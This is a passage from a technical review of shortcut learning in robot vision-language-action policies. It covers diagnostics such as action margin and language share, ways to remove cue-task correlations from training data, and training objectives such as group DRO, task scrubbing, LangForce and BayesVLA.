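Gerigk and colleagues propose two diagnostics that measure both the direction and the size of a change. Let h be the list of numbers obtained by averaging the action tokens' last-layer activity over the tokens. A task's reference point is the average of h over the first images of all its demonstrations, with the correct instruction. The two-bag example has one reference point for "tissue bag" with the left camera and one for "snack bag" with the right.

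Now combine the "snack bag" instruction with left-camera images. One reference point, c(task), shares the instruction with this crossed case, and the other, c(cue), shares the camera. The action margin is

m = (‖h − c(task)‖ − ‖h − c(cue)‖) / ‖c(task) − c(cue)‖,

where ‖ ‖ denotes distance. It runs from −1, when the crossed activity coincides with the reference point for the instructed task, to +1, when it coincides with the one for the cue. A model's score is the average over both crossed combinations.

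Suppose that the activity in all four combinations lies on a straight line, at these invented positions:

| Instruction | Left camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue bag | 10 | 3 |
| Snack bag | 7 | 0 |

With the instruction "snack bag" and the left camera, the activity is at 7. That is 7 units from the reference point with the same instruction and 3 from the one with the same camera, so m = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The other crossed combination also gives 0.4, so in both cases the activity is closer to the cue's task than to the instructed one.

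Language share compares how far the instruction and the cue each move the activity along the line between the reference points. With the image fixed, changing "snack bag" to "tissue bag" moves it from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3, so the language steering S(L) is 3. With the instruction fixed, changing the camera from right to left moves it from 3 to 10 or from 0 to 7, so the cue steering S(V) is 7. Then

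language share = |S(L)| / (|S(L)| + |S(V)|) = 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3.

When the crossed points lie on the line between the reference points, the two diagnostics give the same information, because m = 1 − 2 × language share. They differ when the crossed points lie off the line. If both crossed points were also 24 units to one side of the line, their distances from the reference points would be 25 and about 24.2. The action margin would fall to 0.08, while the language share would stay at 0.3. A margin near zero can therefore mean that the crossed activity is unlike either trained task, as might happen when a robot cannot do the task from an unfamiliar angle.

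A developer can run both diagnostics without moving a robot, by taking recorded images, swapping the instructions and running the network. Gerigk and colleagues calculated the action margin for seven models, each trained with three different distances between the two camera angles, and compared it with the shortcut rate in simulation. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.83. Ignoring ties, this means the two measures put about 11 of every 12 pairs in the same order.

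That is a strong result for a test that requires so little work, although the 21 combinations involve only seven models and one kind of cue. The developer also has to know the cue in advance. A good score on these diagnostics may be less informative if training has targeted attention directly. When the researchers penalised attention to images, language share rose above 90% in every model they tested, but the shortcut rate was still 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5. Language share is measured only on the first image of each episode, so the cue might still determine later parts of the movement.

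### Where the cue enters

Gerigk and colleagues combined the action margin with attention knockout to find out which layers introduce the shortcut. At each layer, they stopped the action tokens from attending to one source, such as the images or the instruction, and calculated

Δm = m(full) − m(knockout).

If the margin is 0.4 normally and 0.1 with the images blocked, Δm is +0.3, so attention to the images at that layer promotes the shortcut. A negative Δm means the blocked source was counteracting the shortcut.

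In all three models for which this analysis was reported, images moved the action towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, attention to the instruction in later layers then largely brought the action back towards the requested task. In models prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction. So a network may still be robust if it encodes the cue and begins to act on it, provided later layers give the instruction enough influence.

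### The same data, different backbones

To see what makes a model robust, the researchers changed parts of SmolVLA while keeping the demonstrations the same. They replaced its backbone, the vision-language model it is built on, with an older version (SmolVLA-V1), PaliGemma (which π0 uses), or Qwen2.5-VL. In another variant, SmolVLA-VLM, they kept the backbone but gave the action expert random initial weights, which removed its earlier training on robot movements. The table shows shortcut rates after ordinary training. The simulation figures average three training runs, and the real-robot figures come from one run each.

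| Cue | SmolVLA | SmolVLA-VLM | SmolVLA-V1 | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (LIBERO) | 0% | 17% | 45% | 99% | 100% |
| Background colour (RoboTwin) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cup colour (real robot) | 0% | – | 17.5% | – | – |
| Cup colour and background (real robot) | 27.5% | – | 100% | – | – |

Larger size did not protect a model from shortcuts, since SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. General ability did not either. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark score of the backbones, but the policy built on it had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate. Among the SmolVLA variants, the one with PaliGemma was the most prone to shortcuts.

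Some of these differences are uncertain because results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points for SmolVLA-V1 with the camera cue and 28 for SmolVLA-VLM. One run with a shortcut rate of about 50% and two with none would produce SmolVLA-VLM's figures. As with the camera cue, SmolVLA avoided the shortcut in RoboTwin but rarely did the requested task, succeeding in only 5% of crossed episodes.

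### Data or architecture?

Xing and colleagues trace shortcuts to the low diversity and lack of overlap they found in robot datasets. They trained three policies in simulation: MiniVLA, a pretrained π0, and Diffusion Policy, which takes no language input. All three relied completely on the shortcut with some versions of the data, but stopped when the researchers varied the camera angles more or brought the two sets of angles closer together. Gerigk and colleagues object that shortcut learning is not solely a property of the dataset, because models trained on identical demonstrations behaved so differently.

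The two results are compatible. Xing and colleagues changed the data and looked at the effect on each model. They deliberately used different settings for different models, so their results can't be used to rank the models, and they leave the role of architecture to future work. Gerigk and colleagues mainly changed the model, and in all their training sets the cue identified the task perfectly. A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, and the network's design and earlier training affect whether the network uses it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already shown this in 2019 with two classifiers, only one of which used the tag on the horse pictures.

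Architecture is harder to separate from pretraining, because replacing a backbone changes its design, size and pretraining data at once. The cleanest comparison is between SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM, which differ only in the action expert's initial weights. With the background cue, their shortcut rates were 0% and 100%, respectively. This points to pretraining, whose effect also depends partly on the data used at that earlier stage.

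Good pretraining data is not enough, however. Xing and colleagues cite π0.5 to support their account, because its developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected more carefully controlled data. But when Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on two tasks with different camera angles, it followed the camera in every crossed episode. To compare the effects of the backbone and the fine-tuning data, researchers would have to train several backbones on datasets that range from perfect correlation to none. That would show whether a robust backbone can make up for poor data, and how much variety a vulnerable one needs.

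## Removing the correlation from the training data

A developer who finds a shortcut can change the data so that the cue no longer identifies the instruction. One way is to hold the cue constant. If a single fixed camera films every task, its angle carries no information about the task, but the robot may then work only from that angle. The developer can also pair each instruction with several values of the cue. The table lists five methods for doing this, from the most direct to the cheapest.

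| Change to the data | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Collect the missing combinations | A robot, the right scenes and time for new demonstrations |
| Add bridge data, in which the groups share a new task | A few new demonstrations in each group's setting |
| Edit the images | A known cue that software can change while the recorded movement stays correct |
| Relabel existing images with other instructions | Scenes that allow other tasks, and a way to generate the movements |
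| Reweight the examples | Some examples of every combination, and a record of the cue in each |

### Collecting the missing combinations

For the two bags, a developer needs only two more kinds of demonstration, one for each crossed cell. With more factors, full coverage soon requires too many demonstrations. Qi and colleagues tested a partial plan on a real robot, using three tasks that each varied two parts of the instruction. Each part had four options, so every task had a grid of 16 instructions. The plan covers the main diagonal, the diagonal beside it, and one column, chosen according to which part of the instruction tends to have too little effect on a policy's actions. In the task that varied a bun's colour and place, the main diagonal alone would pair each colour with only one place. The second diagonal gives most colours a second place.

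The researchers trained GR00T N1.7 on 100 demonstrations per task and tested it on all 16 instructions, three times each.

| Combinations collected | Bun | Pizza | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row and one column | 22.9% | 35.4% | 37.5% |
| Random | 37.5% | 50.0% | 47.9% |
| One column and two diagonals | 54.2% | 62.5% | 66.7% |

Each figure comes from 48 trials, so any single difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but all three differences are in the same direction. On the bun task, the plan also did better than full coverage, which left only about six demonstrations per instruction. The plan did not always do better in simulation. When the verb and the size varied, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of trials with the plan and 68% with random combinations.

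Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, use test results to choose which demonstrations to collect next. They train a policy on a diagonal of the grid, such as transparent cylinders and matt dishes, test it on the whole grid, add demonstrations where it does badly, and repeat. They report gains of more than 45% with 5–10 times fewer demonstrations. The method assumes that a policy can recombine what it learns about separate factors, but they give a case where it can't. In one training scene a lamp on the right points left, in the other a lamp on the left points right, and both lamps light the table. If either lamp points the other way, the object is in darkness, which neither training scene prepares the policy for.

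Xiao and colleagues left colour out of their grid because changing it had little effect on success, whereas Qi and colleagues found colour to be the strongest cue. These findings can both be right, because a policy may still work with a new colour if colour predicted nothing in training, but rely on colour if it identified the task. A developer can therefore keep a factor like colour constant, but should not let it vary with the task.

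A policy that reaches for a memorised place needs training data in which the same instruction requires different movements. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* compares two ways to use 400 demonstrations on a real arm. With objects in new positions, a policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, while one trained on four layouts succeeded in 30 of 40. In familiar positions, the first policy succeeded in all 40 trials and the second in 37. Adding more of the same kind of data did not solve the problem in simulation. As the training set grew from a quarter of the original LIBERO demonstrations to all of them, success on swapped or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points lower than on the original ones.

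Training on rearranged scenes reduced errors only for the parts of the task that the new data varied. In LIBERO-Spatial, every instruction is about moving a bowl. When the instruction gave a new destination, the policy wrongly put the bowl in the old place in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29 before the training. When the instruction named a different object, the policy still picked up the bowl.

### How much variety is enough?

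Xing and colleagues systematically varied the training data in LIBERO-Spatial, where a robot moves a bowl to a plate from one of ten starting positions named in the instruction. They divided the tasks into two groups, filmed each group from its own range of camera angles, and then tested each group from the other group's angles. They varied the width of the ranges, the distance between them, the number of starting positions per group (one to five), and whether the two groups' positions were mixed together or kept apart. They made 200 demonstrations per task by showing 50 recorded movements from four angles each.

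The experiments used Diffusion Policy and MiniVLA, both trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned version of the pretrained π0. People watched videos of the tests and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for ambiguous or mixed behaviour, and 0 for no shortcut. The average score therefore approximates the share of trials with a shortcut.

Wider ranges of camera angles and smaller gaps between them reduced the shortcut in all three policies. The same held for the bowl's positions, except that extra starting positions did not help Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues attribute this exception to the policy's lack of language input. As the data improved, the shortcut score began to fall while crossed success was still zero, so a developer who measured only success would have missed this early progress.

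Two features of the design limit what the experiments show about instructed robots. The researchers removed a second bowl from the scene, so a policy could do every task by finding the only bowl, without reading the instruction. The experiments therefore mainly show when a policy uses the camera angle instead of the bowl's visible position. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together also brings the test angle nearer to angles from which the robot has practised the task, so some of the improvement in success may come from an easier test.

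### When more viewpoints make the shortcut worse

Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own. MiniVLA's crossed success dropped to zero, although the test positions and viewpoints did not change. The first two rows of the table describe this experiment, and the last two show other ways to use 10 viewpoints. All tasks and viewpoints are equally common.

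| Arrangement of ten tasks | Tasks filmed from each viewpoint | Uncertainty about the task, given the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 viewpoints, one for each group of five tasks | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 10 viewpoints, one for each task | 1 | 0 bits |
| 10 viewpoints, five for each group, shared within the group | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 10 viewpoints, shared by all tasks | 10 | 3.32 bits |

With one viewpoint per task, the policy can identify the task from the angle alone. With two viewpoints, the angle only narrows the task down to five possibilities, so the policy still has to look for the bowl. In the third row, the angle gives no more information about the task than it did with two viewpoints, and the policy also sees each task from five angles. The last row is the only one in which the angle gives no information about the task.

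A collection team could easily produce the second row by accident, for example by moving the camera each time it starts a new task. It should instead move the camera during each task and use the same angles for every task.

### Bridging the groups

Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the π0 policy that chose between the tissue bag and the snack bag based on the camera angle. They added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. In a separate attempt, they used software to generate each image from the other camera's viewpoint.

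| Training data | Shortcut score | Crossed success |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object worked even though the training data still never showed either bag from the other bag's camera angle. A policy trained on such data could still use the camera angle to choose between the two bags, but π0 apparently stopped doing so. Once it had to read the instruction under both cameras, using the words for all three objects may have been easier than using them for only one. A different network might keep relying on the camera angle, so a developer who adds bridge data should still test each bag from the other bag's camera angle.

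The researchers ran ten trials per condition, so each policy had about 20 trials across the two crossed conditions. That is too few to establish that the third object works better than synthetic viewpoints.

### Editing the images

Synthetic viewpoints supply the combinations of object and camera position that are missing from the training data. A demonstration with the tissue bag filmed from the left is also rendered from the right, and the recorded movement remains correct because the bag has not moved. Xing and colleagues used ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene from a single image.

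However, the edits can leave a new cue. Real left-camera images still always show the tissue-bag task, while generated ones always show the snack-bag task. A network that can distinguish real images from generated ones could still use the angle for real images, the only kind it will receive on the robot. Passing the original images through the same software could help prevent this, because the software's traces would then appear with both tasks.

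Xing and colleagues swapped objects between images to separate the objects from their surroundings. In their real-robot data, the left camera always showed a banana on a yellow tablecloth, and the right camera always showed a watermelon with no tablecloth. A program cut out the target object, filled in the background, pasted the other object in the same place, and put the original back elsewhere as a distractor. A movement towards a banana then became a demonstration of reaching for a watermelon.

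This lowered π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in SimplerEnv, where the researchers used 242 successful simulated episodes. They did not focus on task success because precise cutting and filling is difficult across different robots and backgrounds. The original real-robot images contained only one of the two objects, but the tests showed both, so some of the improvement on the robot may have come from training on images with a second object in view rather than from the swap.

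An edit can also be physically valid and still do harm. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes an early attempt that mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back and had the simulated robot replay the mirrored movements. The main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, so very similar images with the same instruction called for different movements. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring the scenes from left to right instead, or shifting them in addition to mirroring them, restored the success rate by making the original and edited images look different.

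### Relabelling with other instructions

A recorded scene often allows more tasks than the one the robot performed. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to create counterfactual labels, which are instructions the robot could have followed but did not. If a robot turned right towards a hallway, a label might tell it to turn left towards a door. The same image is then paired with different instructions and actions, so the image alone can no longer determine the action.

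The method has three steps:

1. Find the points in a recording where the robot changed direction or could have done so.
2. Show the image to a vision-language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) and ask for another feasible instruction, together with a simple command such as "turn left".
3. Give that command to a small policy trained on real recordings, which generates the next eight steps of movement.

The small policy takes only six commands. The researchers derived these commands from the recorded movements, so each is closely tied to an action, and the policy is unlikely to act independently of them.

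Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on how much the instruction tells a policy about the action:

I(action; instruction | image) ≥ H(command | image) − H(command | instruction, image).

If every recording at a junction shows a right turn, the first term on the right-hand side is zero. If there are equally many left and right turns, each with an instruction that makes the direction clear, the first term rises to 1 bit and the second stays at zero.

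After filtering, the navigation data contained 16,000 recordings, 65,000 labels for what the robot had done, and 86,000 counterfactual movements. Glossop and colleagues compared a VLA trained on all of this data with one trained without the counterfactual movements. On 27 instructions in an office, a kitchen and a park, with five trials each, the counterfactual data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. They also created 500,000 counterfactual examples for a robot arm. These made little difference when the scene contained only the relevant objects, but doubled the success rate when other objects made other tasks possible.

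Eleven people checked 440 of the labels and judged about 70% of the counterfactual ones fully correct. Some described movements that would probably have ended in a collision. The method also doesn't generate images of what the robot would have seen on the other path. This may be one reason why the robot's success rate in morning tests fell from 63% to 37% when a person walked in front of it. The robot often failed to resume its task afterwards.

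A developer could relabel the demonstrations with the two bags because both bags lay on the table in every one. But the developer would also need a correct movement towards the other bag, which a policy that already follows the camera angle could not provide.

### Reweighting and generated counterexamples

Reweighting requires no new data. If the camera angle matches the task in 990 of 1,000 demonstrations, giving each of the ten exceptions 99 times the weight gives the matched and crossed demonstrations equal total weight, so the angle carries no information about the task. But half of the training signal then comes from ten recordings, which the network may memorise. If there are no exceptions, as with the original bag data, reweighting cannot remove the correlation.

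*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) fills such gaps with generated images. A program edits a photograph until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, either a person or another network, then checks whether the relevant feature has changed. If only the cue has changed, the image joins the training set with its original label, and the classifier trains again. Nobody has to name the cue in advance, because the edits reveal what the classifier responds to.

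The researchers compared this with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on rebalanced data. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of category and cue. Each of the first four tasks used 1,000 images and a strong correlation.

| Task | Cue | Original | Reweighting | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
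| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells | Hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

The method also worked when the cue matched the category in every training image, a case where reweighting is impossible. However, most of the experiments used a teacher network trained on data without the artificial correlation, and a developer dealing with a real shortcut would rarely have such a teacher. A human teacher also succeeded on the squares, while a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The image generator mattered as much as the teacher, since accuracy on the squares and the cancer images did not improve with an older generator.

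Robot data would be harder to generate this way. The program would have to edit every frame of an episode consistently, and it would need a new movement whenever the edit changed where the robot should reach.

### Editing whole robot datasets

Xing and colleagues have not shown that their edits work on the whole of Open X-Embodiment, and they name the computation required and artefacts as obstacles. In *OXE-AugE*, Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) came closer to that scale. They replaced the robot arm in 16 of Open X-Embodiment's sub-datasets with up to nine other robots, which produced 4.4 million episodes. Their program processes up to 75 clips per minute when each clip has 50 frames, so 4.4 million clips of that length would take about 41 days at that rate.

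A physics simulator drew the new arms. When an image-generating model drew them instead, misplaced grippers and distorted shapes reduced the trained policies' success by 27–30%. Fine-tuning with the simulated arms improved success by 24–45% on robot and gripper combinations new to the policies.

Those tests measured transfer to other robots and did not include cases where an instruction conflicted with a cue. The edits make the arm a less reliable sign of which sub-dataset an episode came from, but they don't change the background, the objects or the camera angle. A policy could still identify the sub-dataset from any of these.

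## Removing the shortcut through the training objective or at run time

When developers can't collect or generate the combinations that a dataset lacks, they can change the training objective so that it no longer rewards relying on the cue, or they can correct the outputs of a network that already has the shortcut. Some of these methods require a record of the cue in every example, some require only a record of which task each example belongs to, and some require neither.

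### Training for the worst group

Suppose the demonstrations with the two bags had included a few exceptions, and the trained robot then ran 1,000 test trials with the same proportion of exceptions. These results are invented.

| Instruction | Camera | Trials | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue bag | Left | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| Tissue bag | Right | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Snack bag | Left | 20 | 2 | 10% |
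| Snack bag | Right | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| All | | 1,000 | 967 | 96.7% |

The average looks excellent, but the robot nearly always fails when the instruction names the snack bag and the image comes from the left-hand camera. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and this group supplies only 2% of the examples. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group:

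minimise over θ the value of max R_g(θ), taken over all groups g.

Here θ stands for the network's weights and R_g for the average loss in group g, where a group is one combination of task and cue. The idea grew out of research on robust optimization in the 1990s, and Sagawa and colleagues gave it its usual form for neural networks in 2020. Their algorithm trains on every group at each step, which is more stable than training only on the group that is currently worst. Each group has an importance q_g, which changes after every step:

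q_g ← q_g e^(ηR_g), rescaled so that the importances add up to 1.

Suppose the four groups each start with 25% of the weight, their losses are 0.05, 0.6, 2.3 and 0.05, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the group with the loss of 2.3 would have about 72% of the weight. In practice, its loss would drop as the network trained on it, and weight would shift to other groups. Fixed reweighting depends only on how rare a group is, whereas group DRO also responds to how badly the network is doing on it.

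Group DRO requires the developer to know the task and the cue in every training example, and every combination has to occur. In the original bag data the two crossed groups are empty, so group DRO has no loss to reduce for them. Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels during training. It trains one network, treats the examples that network gets wrong as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second. It still needs some exceptions in the data.

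### When labels and examples are scarce

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five correction methods for image classifiers under conditions that could easily arise in medicine. Data was scarce, the correlation was very strong, and the validation images, which developers use to choose settings, contained the same correlation as the training images.

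Two of the methods were group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on a balanced sample. Two others begin by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with the cue from images without it. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, a for the relevant feature and b for the cue. The projection method replaces b with the same typical value for every image, so b no longer distinguishes them. The other method leaves b unchanged but adds a penalty to the loss equal to the square of the output's sensitivity to b. The fifth was Bender and colleagues' method, which generates counterexamples and has a teacher label them.

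The first four methods need group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore ran each of them twice, once with the true labels and once with labels obtained by clustering heat maps, the technique that had revealed the blue padding around the aeroplanes.

The three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour generally outperformed group DRO and last-layer retraining, and the counterexample method was the most consistent. Both authors had helped to develop that method, whose teacher supplies information that the other methods don't receive. They also applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut. Developers normally use it from the start of training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would work when used that way.

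Their account of the practical obstacles is more widely useful. Sorting heat maps often failed to recover the groups when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. Deep feature reweighting can use only as many examples from each group as the smallest group contains, so if the smallest of four groups has five images, the balanced sample has 20. Choosing settings is just as hard, because with five crossed images in the validation set, a single image changes the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the choice between two settings may come down to luck. This problem is even worse for a robot developer with no crossed demonstrations.

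### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues developed a method for VLAs that needs a task label for each demonstration but no label for the cue. They call it task scrubbing. During training, the following happens at every step:

1. The policy converts the camera images into tokens, and the program averages them.
2. A small classifier guesses the task from this average, without seeing the instruction.
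3. Gradient descent adjusts the classifier to guess better.
4. The program reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient before passing it back to the layers that produced the image tokens. Those layers therefore change in the direction that makes the task harder to guess.
5. The policy also learns to imitate the demonstrated actions, as it would in ordinary training.

If L(action) is the ordinary loss and L(task) the classifier's loss, the classifier tries to lower L(task), while the visual layers try to lower

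L(action) − w L(task).

The number w controls the strength of the scrubbing. Some VLAs keep their visual layers fixed during training, so the researchers gave these models a small trainable component that initially leaves the image tokens unchanged.

The next table compares ordinary training with scrubbing for the two LIBERO tasks filmed from very different camera angles. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

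| Model | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | Success on trained pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing eliminated the observed shortcut in every model except π0.5. It worked in two of π0.5's three runs, but the third still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. On a real robot with cup colour and background as the cues, SmolVLA-V1's crossed success rose from 0% to 100% in 40 trials, although only one network was trained per condition.

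SmolVLA improved a lot even though it had no shortcut to remove, so a rise in crossed success can come from better execution as well as better instruction following.

Scrubbing leaves the task identifiable from the image tokens, as the earlier probe results showed. Gerigk and colleagues attribute this to changes in the visual layers during training. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below because the visual layers kept changing how they encoded the task as the classifier learned the encoding. A new probe can identify the task because it is trained on the finished network, where the encoding is fixed. While the policy was learning to act, however, the words were a more stable guide to the task than the images. In the terms used for predicting shortcuts, scrubbing makes the cue less available to the network without making it less predictive.

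Success on the trained pairings fell more in RoboTwin, the two-armed simulator in which the background colour was the cue. π0.5's success rate dropped from 97% to 57%, and SmolVLA-VLM's from 95% to 50%. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the background may be a stronger cue than the camera angle. Another possible reason is that the classifier cannot distinguish relevant from irrelevant information. Once an arm is moving towards the red mat, the image legitimately reveals the task, and scrubbing may disturb that information too.

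Developers must also choose w for each model and task, since the best values ranged from 0.175 to 12. Gerigk and colleagues chose each value by training one network per setting and measuring its crossed success and shortcut rate, which is possible only when the developer already has a cue to test. They regard choosing w from ordinary performance alone as an open problem. They also tested only pairs of tasks, so it is unclear how scrubbing would work on a dataset with hundreds of tasks.

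### Why forcing attention toward the words can fail

Scrubbing raised the language share, which measures how much the instruction affects the action compared with the cue. Gerigk and colleagues therefore tried a more direct method that requires no knowledge of the task or the cue. They penalized attention to the images by adding the average attention from action tokens to image tokens to the loss. This removed the shortcut from SmolVLA-V1, but π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%.

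One reason may be that a token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its content. An image token with a weight of 0.05 and content of size 40 contributes 2, while an instruction token with a weight of 0.95 and content of size 1 contributes 0.95. A network trained with this penalty could therefore attend less to the image tokens but make their content larger.

Visual information can also reach the action through the instruction tokens, which Jiang and colleagues' probes showed can absorb it. A policy could therefore attend almost entirely to these tokens and still receive information about the camera angle. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the amount of attention does not fully measure how information flows, but they did not establish which route π0 used.

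Neither route explains π0's high language share, but that measure covers only the first image of each episode.

### Rewarding dependence on the instruction

Another approach is to make the training objective favour actions that depend on the instruction. LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, needs no labels beyond the instructions already in the data. It starts from a ratio that compares two policies, one that receives the image v and the instruction ℓ, and one that receives only the image:

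log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

The left side measures how much more likely the instruction makes the action a. Suppose the image alone would lead the robot to take the tissue bag 90% of the time. If the instruction names the tissue bag and raises this to 99%, the left side is about 0.14 bits. If the instruction names the snack bag and raises the probability of taking it from 10% to 99%, the left side is about 3.3 bits. An objective that rewards this quantity therefore gives the most credit when the instruction leads the robot to an action that the image alone would make unlikely.

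To train both policies in one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 special tokens, called action queries, and let only these tokens pass information to the part that produces movements. Each token in the backbone can attend only to those before it. When the order is image, queries, instruction, the queries can use only the image. When the order is image, instruction, queries, they can use both. The total loss is

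0.7 × L(image and instruction) + 0.3 × L(image only) − 0.1 × LLR.

The first two terms are errors in predicting the demonstrated action. The image-only error trains only the part that produces movements, so the backbone cannot learn the shortcut from it. The last term, the log-likelihood ratio, rewards the network when the queries help it predict the words of the instruction. At run time the robot uses only the ordering that puts the instruction before the queries, so LangForce adds no computation then.

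LangForce raised average success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries without the new objective raised it only to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. Success on the 24 RoboCasa tasks rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a real robot arm trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy.

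Lian and colleagues reported these gains in task success, but did not measure how often the robot followed a cue that conflicted with its instruction. The vegetable test comes closest to measuring this because the scene was the same for all four tasks, but better grasping could also have contributed to the gain there.

The objective as implemented also differs from the theory. When the instruction comes last, the network computes the queries from the image alone, so they contain no information about the instruction beyond what the image contains. With an ideal predictor, the ratio would then be zero. Part of the benefit may come from another source, such as practice in predicting words, which could keep the backbone from losing its language ability. In one example from Lian and colleagues, the ordinary policy answered a mathematics question with gibberish, whereas the LangForce version solved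 it.

### Learning what is possible before what is requested

Xu and colleagues separate the same two influences into stages. Their method, BayesVLA, factorizes the policy as

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) L(ℓ | v, a).

The first factor, the prior, proposes actions that make sense in the scene. The second, the likelihood, scores how well each proposal fits the instruction. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.9 to grasping the tissue bag and 0.1 to grasping the snack bag. If the instruction names the snack bag, the likelihood might be 0.05 for the tissue bag and 0.95 for the snack bag. The products are 0.045 and 0.095, so after normalization the snack bag has a probability of about 68%.

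Training follows the same division. The first stage learns the prior without instructions. The second freezes the prior and trains a small set of additional layers that receive the instructions. Xu and colleagues generally use half of the demonstrations for each stage, so that the second cannot succeed just by copying what the first has memorised. They argue that the frozen prior has already reached the lowest loss possible without language, so any further improvement must come from the instruction. They report that their method generalizes better to unseen instructions, objects and environments than existing methods do.

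The argument fails when the image completely determines the action. In the original bag data, the first stage could learn to choose the bag by the camera angle and leave no error for the second stage to correct. This is blocking, which also occurred in the pigeons that had already memorised their pictures. Xu and colleagues warn that the second stage needs instructions that are varied enough.

For grasping, however, BayesVLA can take its prior from AnyGrasp, a separate model that was trained on a large collection of possible grasps and proposes ways to hold any object in view. This prior would suggest both bags from either camera, so the second stage would still need to choose between them. Because the second stage's layers also receive image information, it could choose by camera angle if its training data allowed it. The developer therefore still needs data in which the instruction determines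 which object to grasp.

### Making the cue insufficient

Liu and colleagues' method, PerturBot, keeps the ordinary loss and changes the training examples. It addresses three shortcuts that the developer has to identify beforehand. A robot may reach for whatever is prominent in its wrist camera's view, choose an action from the noun in the instruction while ignoring the verb, or lift its arm after its gripper has closed on nothing.

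- **Distractors in the wrist image.** An editing program inserts a plausible object away from the path of the grasp, so the recorded movement remains correct.
- **Detailed captions.** A vision-language model describes each step of a recording, including the action, the hand, the object's distinguishing features and its position. At run time the robot still receives ordinary instructions.
- **Relabelled failures and random movements.** The researchers cut these recordings into usable segments and label each with what the robot actually did, such as moving an empty gripper to the left and opening it.

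π0.5 was trained to put a named object into a named container and tested on 50 new layouts. Two of the shortcuts were measured in separate sets of 50 trials.

| Training | Success | Chose the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| With distractors | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| With detailed captions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| With relabelled segments | 56% | 64% | 44% |
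| All three | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| Twice as many ordinary demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |

With 50 trials, the small gains in success from each change alone could be due to chance. The effects on the shortcuts are clearer. Distractors mainly reduced reaches for the wrong object, and relabelled segments mainly reduced empty lifts. Removing the wrist camera made the robot least likely to choose the distractor, but it did so by removing information the robot needed for the task.

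Keeping the recorded action correct matters as much as varying the scene. When Liu and colleagues placed the distractors at random, sometimes in the path of the grasp, success was 40%, compared with 52% when they kept the path clear. A person demonstrating the task would have moved around an object in the way, so the recorded action was wrong when a distractor blocked the path. Relabelling can show the robot what an unsuccessful movement looks like, but it cannot teach a recovery that nobody recorded.

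### Rewarding the choice of tool

For an agent that learns by reinforcement, a developer can reward the decision as well as the result. The agent in *Spurious Tool Use* received credit only for a correct final answer, so a needless web search cost it nothing. The repair subtracts 0.5 for each needless tool call:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of needless calls.

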